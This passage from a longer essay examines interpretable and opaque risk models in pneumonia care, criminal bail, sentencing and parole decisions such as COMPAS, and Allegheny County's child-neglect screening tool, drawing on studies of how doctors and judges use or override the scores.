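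The network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, including 132 who had been treated in hospital. Five of the 394 (1.3%) had a bad outcome, compared with five of the 280 (1.8%) whom doctors had sent home. This makes the network look slightly safer than the doctors and much cheaper, but the calculation still assumes that the 132 hospital patients would have done just as well at home.

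### A model that a doctor can edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, which is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. If p is the chance of death, the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here β₀ sets the average risk, and each function f turns one fact about the patient into points that raise or lower it. In logistic regression every f is a straight line. In an additive model it can be any curve, so a doctor can see on a graph of points against age where the risk starts to climb. Caruana and colleagues prefer a version that also includes a few terms for pairs of facts, such as age together with cancer, which they display as heat maps. Their pneumonia model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

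An average risk of 10% corresponds to a starting score of about −2.2. Being under 50 subtracts about 0.27 points, which lowers the risk to just under 8% if everything else is average. Being 86 adds about 0.35 points and raises it to nearly 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point, which raises the risk from 10% to at least about 23%. These terms are the whole calculation, so a doctor can go through them for any patient and see exactly how much each one contributed to the total.

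Asthma has its own graph, which again showed it lowering the predicted risk. A doctor can set the term to zero or redraw the graph so that asthma adds points, but neither edit is entirely satisfactory. Setting it to zero treats asthma as harmless, and the records don't show how large a positive number should be. Editing one graph also doesn't correct the others. If wheezing, for example, partly stands in for asthma, its graph may carry some of the same error. This is probably why Caruana insists on keeping a suspect factor in the model during training. Without it, related factors would absorb its effect, and people would be unlikely to look for it there.

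The graphs also show that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care is again the cause, but say that someone would have to investigate before editing those terms. The predicted risk also jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. The first jump might reflect retirement or a change of insurance, and the second might be an accident of the data. A doctor can see what an additive model calculates, but she still has to work out which patterns come from the disease and which from how hospitals treat it.

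The additive models were at least as accurate as the opaque ones on this task. The table gives discrimination scores for pneumonia deaths and for a much larger task, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

| Model | Can people read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
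| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The comparison includes no neural network, but if the 1990s network had a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression, it would roughly match the best additive model. The additive model is also less readable in the second task, where it has more than 4,000 terms, more than anyone would check in full. A doctor could still see which terms mattered most for one patient, but finding hidden rules like the asthma one would be far harder than in the pneumonia model, which has 56 terms.

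### Rudin and London on opaque models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and the philosopher Alex John London took opposing positions on models like the network. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) describes both. Rudin holds that people should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision only if they have first shown that no interpretable model performs as well. She thinks an interpretable model usually can when the inputs are meaningful items such as age and blood pressure, partly because developers who can read a model find and correct faults in the data.

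London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium works. He thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain why. He argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy. His view resembles Durán and Jongsma's computational reliabilism.

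The pneumonia case mostly supports Rudin. A readable rule exposed the problem, the team could correct a readable model, and they gave up little accuracy by choosing one. But the rule only helped because someone who read it knew that asthma is dangerous. The 1990s team also missed similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease, even though they had readable models.

London could fairly reply that nobody had validated the network in the sense he means. A test on past hospital patients is much weaker evidence than a drug trial. The 1997 paper proposed a study closer to a drug trial, in which some doctors, chosen at random, would see a model's advice and others wouldn't. The researchers would then compare deaths, serious illness and the number of patients treated at home. The 2005 paper cites a trial of this kind with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a mortality model's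 output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

A trial might still have missed the asthma problem. Suppose doctors see the model's advice for 1,000 patients but not for another 1,000, and each group includes 50 people with asthma. If the advice leads doctors to send 25 of those 50 home, and the risk of death for those 25 rises from 6% to 25%, about five more people die. With around 110 deaths expected in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 14. The researchers would have to think of checking asthma patients separately, and even then they would find roughly eight deaths against three, which is worrying but inconclusive.

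The doctors in the trial might also have ignored the advice. They already considered asthma patients to be at high risk, which is how the misleading pattern arose. If they kept admitting these patients, the trial would show no harm, and a hospital whose staff trusted the model more could then adopt it and get a worse result. Doctors at both hospitals would know enough to override the advice, but only some would do so.

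A causal analysis would have been more useful, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the network. The researchers needed to check whether their data showed how each kind of patient would fare at home. The first dataset didn't, because everyone in it had been in hospital. They could then have listed the groups that received unusually intensive care and treated any low-risk prediction for them as suspect. This would have flagged asthma, and perhaps pregnancy. They still wouldn't have known the risk at home, though, and randomly sending seriously ill people home to measure it would be unethical, as Cooper and colleagues note.

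They could also have tested the network by switching "asthma" from yes to no for each patient and seeing how the prediction changed. This is easy to do for 46 facts one at a time but laborious for combinations, and a neural network's predictions can depend on combinations of many facts at once.

London's comparison with drugs has a weakness. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. One reply they quote is that a doctor prescribing lithium knows her own reasons, and can withhold it if her patient is very unlike the people in the trials. A doctor who gets only a risk score from a network can't tell whether the score depends on something that makes her patient an exception. Another reply is that a model's results may not carry over even to a different hospital in the same city. A model for detecting eye disease outperformed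 specialists during training, but couldn't grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

So Rudin's rule was the right one for the Pittsburgh team to follow, but reading the model isn't the most basic safeguard. Even if the team had read every term and found nothing strange, they would still have been using the risks of patients treated in hospital to decide who could go home.

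### What a readable model costs today

The case for interpretable models would be weaker if they were much less accurate. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) summarizes a comparison of many models on nearly 100 datasets. In 70% of cases, people could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy. This supports trying an interpretable model first, but it also implies some loss of accuracy in the other 30%, and nobody can tell in advance which group a new medical task belongs to.

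The comparison also predates the tabular foundation models of 2025 and 2026, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables of data so they can make predictions from a new table with little or no further training. They are as opaque as other large networks. Where they predict better than the models in the 2023 comparison, the 70% figure is out of date. A hospital choosing a model now should compare an additive model with one of them on its own patients.

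A small loss of accuracy can matter when a model advises on many patients. The 2005 paper estimates that each one-point drop in the percentage of emergency pneumonia patients admitted to hospital would save the United States about $89 million a year in 1994 prices, and concludes that small gains in accuracy are worth pursuing. But the estimate depends on the assumption that patients who do well in hospital would do equally well at home, and a more accurate network wouldn't make that more likely.

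A hospital can sometimes use an accurate but opaque model and still get an explanation of its output. Developers can add a second program that, for instance, highlights the part of a scan that influenced the model most. Hatherley and colleagues point out that such explanations only approximate what the model does. A doctor may see the right part of the scan highlighted and still not know why the model classified it as dangerous.

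### How doctors respond to the advice

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate model may be better for patients if doctors can understand it. A prediction doesn't help a patient if the doctor ignores it, and they cite research in which people were more likely to reject an algorithm that seemed opaque.

Suppose doctors alone make the right decision 80% of the time, an opaque model is right 90% of the time, and a readable one 88%. If doctors follow the opaque model in half of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, they are right 85% of the time. If they follow the readable model in 80% of cases, chosen the same way, they are right 86.4% of the time, which is higher only because they use that model more.

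These numbers are invented, and real doctors might behave differently. They might follow a readable model even when it is wrong. Reluctance to use an opaque model can also fade as its record grows, as it did among the hurricane forecasters. A designer who expects doctors to reject an opaque model has a practical reason to build a readable one, but that reason lasts only as long as their reluctance does. Patients may have other priorities. In a citizens' jury that Hatherley and colleagues cite, people were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other areas.

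What doctors want from a model also depends on how they will use it. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues describe, some pathologists wanted an AI to be as accurate as possible. Others could tolerate more mistakes because they only wanted it to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves. A doctor who sends an asthma patient home because the model wrongly rated them low risk gets no such second look, and may not learn of the mistake until the patient can't breathe.

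### What patients should be told

Some American states require doctors to tell patients what a reasonable patient would want to know before treatment, while others require what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, applies the reasonable-patient standard and argues that such a patient would want to know about an AI's role in the judgment. Courts already consider who makes a medical decision, for example when one surgeon replaces another or a trainee takes part. Rodriguez proposes that doctors disclose an AI's involvement once it is more than a background tool and contributes meaningfully to a diagnosis or choice of treatment. The proposal doesn't require a technical explanation or give patients a right to refuse the AI.

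Telling a pneumonia patient that a computer had rated her as low risk would have given her only limited protection. She could ask the doctor to reconsider, but she couldn't point out the mistake unless she learned that the model counted her asthma in her favor. The doctor could tell her this if the rating came from the additive model, and either of them might then see that it made no sense. If it came from the network, she would have to object without knowing how the rating was produced.

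Blackman and Veerapen doubt that a lack of explanation by itself prevents informed consent. They compare it with cases in which doctors diagnose an illness without knowing its cause, or by ruling out the alternatives. The argument they examine depends on whether patients need to understand how a diagnosis was reached, or only the likely benefits and harms of what the doctor proposes. Even if patients need to understand only the benefits and harms, the pneumonia patient would have been misinformed. To choose between home and hospital, she needed to know her risk in each, but the models predicted only her risk with the care that patients like her usually got in hospital.

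*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes a commentary by two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and that a doctor has to answer for that choice. They think she can do so only if she "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out.

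Before sending an asthma patient home, she needs to know whether "low risk" means low risk at home or low risk in intensive care. The model's developers can tell her that even if nobody can explain the network, and she doesn't need to understand every step of its calculation.

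## Risk scores in American bail, sentencing and parole decisions

American courts and parole boards use risk scores to help decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail, whether an offender should go to prison, and whether a prisoner can leave early. A typical score estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Most of these scores come from formulas simple enough for a clerk to work out by hand. When people couldn't learn how a score worked, it was usually because a company kept the formula secret.

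### A secret score at sentencing

COMPAS is the best-known of the secret scores. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate their risk from 1 to 10. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that created it, treats the weights given to the answers as a trade secret.

The leading case on the use of COMPAS is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Yet the report containing the scores included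 a warning that they weren't meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be.

Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose calculation was secret. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers printed in the report, such as how often police had arrested him, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. But he couldn't tell which answers had mattered. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. He believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. Neither side could look at the formula to settle this, and the court allowed the use of sex either way because including sex made the predictions more accurate.

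The court let judges keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely outside prison, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must include a warning that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has checked its accuracy in Wisconsin, and that it was designed for prison and probation staff. The court expected judges to use their own discretion, and cited state guidance predicting that staff would disagree with a score in about 10% of cases.

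A judge can meet these conditions without changing much. The trial judge in Loomis's case said afterwards that he would have given the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Nobody could test his claim, because a sentencing hearing cannot be rerun without the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to maintain, because a score that judges consider will sometimes decide a close case.

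Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. They then refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Abrahamson dissented from that refusal, writing that the court "needed all the help it could get."

### The answer to question 19

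Secrecy more clearly harmed Glenn Rodríguez, whose case the lawyer Rebecca Wexler describes in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). At 16 he took part in an armed robbery that left a man dead. He had since spent about 26 years in prison in New York, the last ten without a disciplinary infraction, and had trained service dogs for wounded veterans. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him. One of its main concerns was his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

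New York's version of COMPAS uses the prisoner's official disciplinary record, but question 19 also asks the evaluator whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues." Rodríguez's evaluator ticked yes. Rodríguez compared results with other prisoners and found a man whose answers matched his on everything except that question. He also learned of a prisoner whose score dropped from 8 to 1 when an evaluator changed the same answer from yes to no. Some men who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked no.

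Rodríguez complained, and in September the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should be changed. But nobody produced a new score. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the old score, and this time the commissioners released him despite it.

Wexler also wrote about the case in The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), where she says that without the weights Rodríguez couldn't explain the effect of the error or persuade anyone to correct it. In her longer account, he worked out the effect with the help of other prisoners and persuaded the coordinator, but the prison failed to act. If Northpointe had published the formula, he could have calculated the effect directly, but he would still have needed someone with a duty to correct the score. Northpointe could also have kept the formula secret and recalculated his score with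 the answer changed, which would have shown him how much the error mattered, the thing he most needed to know.

The board could have overridden the score at the first hearing, as it did at the second. Louisiana has removed that option. According to ProPublica, a new law prevents prisoners with moderate or high risk ratings from pleading their case to the state's parole board. One of them is Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair whom the state's scoring system rated a moderate risk. The board might well have seen his condition as a broken-leg case if it had been allowed to consider it. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have such ratings, although some of them wouldn't be eligible for parole anyway.

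### What the secrecy protects

The secrecy would be easier to defend if COMPAS predicted better than public formulas. In a footnote to her opinion in Loomis's case, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues. They found that a model with only four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

COMPAS itself may not be much more complex than that. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, reports that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS point to something close to a simple additive formula. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) instead describes it as a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. Researchers could settle this disagreement if they could see the formula.

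Other scores are open, such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. It adds up whole-number points for the defendant's age and eight items of criminal history. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one advanced machine-learning model in actual use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest that complex models gain little here because there are so few inputs. None of the scores is very accurate. In one review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, ratings of how well the tools separated higher-risk from lower-risk defendants ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. A court could therefore probably insist on a public, readable formula with little loss of accuracy and considerable benefit to defendants.

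### Judges against the algorithm at the same release rate

Even when a judge can read the formula, she has to decide when to depart from it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how well bail judges do this, using 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions. The judges were trained in the system and could redo the sums themselves, so the scores weren't opaque to them. The algorithm recommended detaining the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of its recommendations to release.

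By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant misses court or is arrested again before the case ends. That gives the judges and the algorithm the same aim. A simple comparison of their results would still be unfair, because some judges override the algorithm only because they are more lenient. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 84 of 100 defendants and a judge releases 90. She will probably see more misconduct even if she agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest. The researchers therefore ask what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 90 defendants with the lowest scores. For judge j, the effect of her discretion is

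Δⱼ = Mⱼ − M_alg(Rⱼ).

Here Rⱼ is the share of defendants she releases, Mⱼ is the share of those released who then commit misconduct, and M_alg(Rⱼ) is the misconduct rate the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. A positive Δⱼ means her choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

M_alg is hard to measure because the algorithm's 90 would include some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. To estimate it, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants whose scores fall below some cut-off, one judge might release 85% and another 95%, and each has a misconduct rate among those she released. The researchers plotted these misconduct rates against the judges' release rates, fitted a line and extended it to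 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs to cover all the judges' release rates.

The method assumes that the line continues in the same direction beyond the data. That seems reasonable, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and several other ways of extending the line gave similar results. But the study would have found almost nothing without the random assignment. If the researchers had allowed for every possible way the detained defendants might have behaved, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

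With the line, the researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although that figure has a wide margin of error. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

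The judges also seem to have detained many of the wrong people. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, or about 13 in every 100 defendants overall. If they had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 in every 100 would have committed misconduct. So releasing the other 17 would have added only one or two cases, which would make the detained defendants less risky on average than the released ones. This is a rough calculation from uncertain estimates, but a system meant to detain the most dangerous defendants should produce the opposite result.

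### What the better judges used

The better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which was the only clear difference in background between them and the other judges. They weren't more experienced, and they overrode the algorithm at least as often.

They also used the facts in the algorithm's formula much as the other judges did. The researchers trained one model to imitate the better judges' decisions and another to imitate the rest, using only those facts. The two models performed almost equally well, and both were slightly less accurate than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, while the others did worse than theirs. This suggests that both groups used information outside the formula, but only the better judges used the kind that improved their decisions.

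In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Court records show that the weaker judges were also harder on defendants who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were easier on defendants whom court staff had flagged for a warning sign, such as a threat to a victim, even though these flags do predict misconduct.

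The weaker judges also became less likely to release unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Their release rate fell by about 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

Part of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions of release they set rather than from prediction. They set cash bail less often and were more likely to require drug treatment or supervision. If treatment reduces misconduct, these judges would have lower misconduct rates even if they were no better at identifying risky defendants. That would still be a good reason to let them override the algorithm, since it doesn't prescribe treatment.

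A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well. A court could therefore track how each judge's overrides turn out before deciding how much freedom to give her, as Meehl wanted. But most judges hear too few cases for anyone to be confident about a particular judge. Angelova and colleagues also cite evidence from outside the courts, a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires.

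### Two trials of the same score

Randomized trials have tested whether judges make better decisions when they can see a score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on one in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing there, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. In 1,891 cases, the researchers randomized whether the judge saw the PSA and the recommendation that came with it.

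The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved without it, or gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved. They could count errors of the second kind but not of the first, since nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The trial's design solves this. The unknown number of wrongly imposed cash bails equals the number of all defendants who would have behaved on a signature bond, minus those who got one and did behave. Chance made the two groups of cases alike, so the share of defendants who would have behaved is the same in both and cancels out. What remains is

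difference in error rate = (difference in share given a signature bond who misbehaved) − (difference in share given a signature bond who behaved).

Both shares are out of all defendants in the group, and both can be counted. Seeing the score made no difference to the judges' error rate. The researchers also estimated that following every recommendation would have led to more errors over missed court dates and violent crime than the judges made, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

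Some of the same researchers ran a larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 cases in which judges decided from documents alone, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The judges had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal records they chose to look up and, in about half of the cases, the PSA. The table shows how often judges and the score agreed, as percentages of all cases in each group. "Lenient" means release without cash bail.

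| | Dane, score hidden | Dane, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lenient | 54.1 | 57.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| Only the judge lenient | 20.7 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Only the score lenient | 9.4 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| Both strict | 15.8 | 18.2 | 29.0 | 30.3 |

The recommendations were about equally strict in Dane County and Utah, advising against simple release in roughly 35% of cases, but the judges differed. Without the score, judges in Dane County imposed cash bail on about a quarter of defendants, while those in Utah denied about four-fifths release without cash bail. Most overrides in Dane County were therefore more lenient than the recommendation, and nearly all of those in Utah were harsher. Seeing the score raised the share of defendants whom Utah judges released without cash bail from about 18% to 24%.

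The Utah judges may have had relevant information that the score left out. In some cases, the score would have recommended release but was hidden from the judges. Within two years, police rearrested 9.8% of the people the judges released in these cases and 14.0% of those given cash bail. Still, 86% of the people given cash bail weren't rearrested. Imai and colleagues warn that these figures can't show whether the judges or the score was right, because nobody knows what those people would have done without cash bail. It may have kept some of them from offending and made others more likely to offend.

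As in the pneumonia case, the judge needs to know the risk under each decision, but the score estimates only the risk if the defendant is released. Two defendants with the same 30% risk may need different decisions if cash bail would prevent one from offending but not the other. Imai and colleagues propose scores that compare the likely results of each decision, including the harm of jailing someone who would not have offended.

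### Why the results differ

The city study, which seems to favor algorithms, and the Dane County trial, which seems to favor judges, measure different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the number of releases fixed, so the judges' results depend only on how well they pick whom to release. In Dane County, the recommendation came with its own cut-off, which was stricter than the judges'. Imposing cash bail on someone with a 30% chance of missing court counts as an error 70% of the time. If a needless cash bail counts as much as a missed court date, a strict rule will do badly even if it ranks people well. Violent crime is rarer still, so a judge who never imposed cash bail might have beaten both the score and her colleagues when the outcome was violent crime. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the Dane County result is good evidence that the cut-off was too strict, but it isn't good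 evidence that the judges were better at predicting.

The trial also does not show that the score contained no useful information for the judges. When judges saw the score, they agreed with it only about six percentage points more often. If those were the only decisions that changed, and 60% of the changes were right, accuracy would have risen by about one percentage point. A trial of 1,891 cases would probably be too small to detect that.

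The settings also differed. The mid-Atlantic city built its algorithm from its own defendants' records and kept updating it, while Dane County used a score designed for the whole country. The city's judges usually decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the report left out.

Other research suggests that algorithms predict risk better than judges do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. Simulations suggested that an algorithm could have cut crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people with no more crime. Real courts have not achieved gains of this size. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have changed bail and sentencing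 decisions modestly at most, partly because judges often override them.

### Who gets the blame

A judge who releases someone against a recommendation takes the blame if that person then commits a crime, but a judge who followed a recommendation to release can cite it in her defense. Albright's study of Kentucky judges suggests that this affects their decisions.

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges already had a prediction of each defendant's risk, and the formula behind it stayed the same. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk defendants, for whom the state made no recommendation. The new policy also required judges to look at the prediction, which some hadn't been doing, so Albright separated the two effects. She estimates that judges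 had already been using the predictions in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had none of the risk factors in the formula. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the prediction added no new information. Even so, lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points.

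Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because some of it goes to whoever designed the recommendation. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, since judges may also have followed the recommendation because they took it as a statement of what the state now wanted from them. On either account, a judge may follow a recommendation without finding it convincing. It also matters a great deal which way the recommendation leans. In Kentucky it shielded judges from blame for releasing people, but a stricter one would presumably shield them from blame for detaining people.

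### Whether judges' reasons are any better

Critics of COMPAS assume that a judge's decision, unlike a secret score, can come with reasons. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that this contrast often involves a double standard. A judge explains a sentence by stating her reasons. She doesn't have to show what went on in her brain, and her stated reasons may not be her real ones. They argue that if this is good enough for judges, we should require the same kind of practical reasons from an algorithm, not a full account of its inner workings.

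Plenty of evidence shows that judges' stated reasons can be misleading. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on what the prosecutor asked for. In a 2001 experiment, a rule with only two factors best predicted the bail decisions of three-quarters of the participants. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city are unlikely to have told a defendant that they were keeping him in jail because of what a stranger had done that week.

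Parole boards may be worse. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) reviewed a sample of parole interviews in New York and found that in 40% of them the board had denied parole at least partly because of ill-defined concerns about public safety, sometimes even when the prisoner had a low COMPAS score. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) finds that boards across the country may deny parole for reasons that are unclear or unrelated to whether people are ready to go home.

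Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that in some situations people should demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans. One reason to think so is that people can make use of each other's stated reasons because they think in broadly similar ways. If a judge tells a defendant that his drinking worried her, he knows roughly what she means and what might change her mind. An algorithm can go wrong in ways that no person would, and an explanation phrased like a human reason could hide the fault. Finding it may require knowing how the algorithm was built.

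A judge's reasons are also useful even when they aren't the whole truth, because they must be lawful and fit the facts, and a higher court can review them. The judge had openly treated Loomis as involved in the shooting, so Loomis knew to challenge this on appeal, though he lost on that point.

Nobody can follow every step of a judge's reasoning, so the charge of a double standard is strongest against people who would ban a complex model because nobody can follow all of its steps. It is much weaker against people who object to COMPAS, because Northpointe, unlike a judge, could have published its weights, or at least shown them to the defence under a court order not to pass them on. Wexler points out that courts already do this with trade secrets in business disputes, and that the maker of one DNA-testing program lets defendants examine its code on those terms.

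It is also easier to check an algorithm's reasons than a judge's. Anyone with access to COMPAS could rerun it with one answer changed, but no one can do that with a judge, so asking more of the algorithm is partly just asking for what is available. (Europeans have some legal rights to reasons of this kind, for instance over credit scores.)

Judges could still be asked to explain more than they do now. Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any risk score they consider, and its relevance to the case. If judges also had to record why they departed from a score, a defendant could dispute the reason at the time, and the court could later check which kinds of reason had turned out to be right.

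## Child-neglect hotline screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Staff can override the score, and a supervisor who overrides one of the highest scores has to write down why. The county has given outside researchers its data and let them watch hotline staff at work. Their studies describe well what information staff have that the model lacks, but they don't settle whether the model predicts the right thing.

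### How the score works

When someone calls the hotline about a child, a worker takes the details and looks up public records on the family. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse. Most reports allege neglect, and for these the worker recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. During an investigation, the investigator visits the home and may offer the family services or, if the child is in serious danger, ask a court to remove the child.

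Until 2016, hotline staff relied on their own judgment and whatever records they had time to read. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to a 2024 research summary by the county's Department of Human Services. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The developers built it from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. It uses county records such as earlier neglect reports, jail stays and mental health treatment, but not race.

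The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering about a twentieth of the children in the original data. Staff see only the highest score in the family, so they see high scores more often than those proportions suggest. If each of three siblings had an independent 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, 39% of families with three children would have at least one who did. Real siblings share much of their data, so the true figure is lower.

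The county adds a recommendation at each end of the scale. If the score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. Only a supervisor can override it. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate, and supervisors can override that too. For other families, the screen shows a number and there is no default. Investigators and later caseworkers never see the score.

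### When the screen showed the wrong score

For more than two years after the launch, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. Database queries often returned zero instead of the correct value, such as the number of earlier reports. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that hotline workers didn't know about it. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low.

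The fault caused staff to see false scores, in effect an experiment that nobody could ethically have run on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 reports for which staff saw a score but were free to decide. (Chouldechova had earlier written a paper on the tool's development with one of its developers.) The researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared families who had the same displayed score but different correct scores. Staff who simply followed the screen would have treated these families alike.

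Staff did not rely only on the displayed score. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, and around 30% of the others. The results supported these decisions, since more than half of the investigated families in the first group went on to receive services, compared with 15% in the second. Families whose correct score made them subject to the high-risk default were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

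Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. When the screen wrongly showed the high-risk notice, they still investigated 57% of the families, compared with 66% of all families with the notice. But some of the wrongly flagged families may have had correct scores only just below the cut-off.

The study shows that wrong scores did limited damage, but it can't show how often workers "caught" them in the sense of recognizing them as wrong. The workers could still open the correct records, where a family with many earlier reports looked worrying even if the software had counted none. A worker who ignored the score and read the records would have made the same decisions as one who noticed that the score was wrong.

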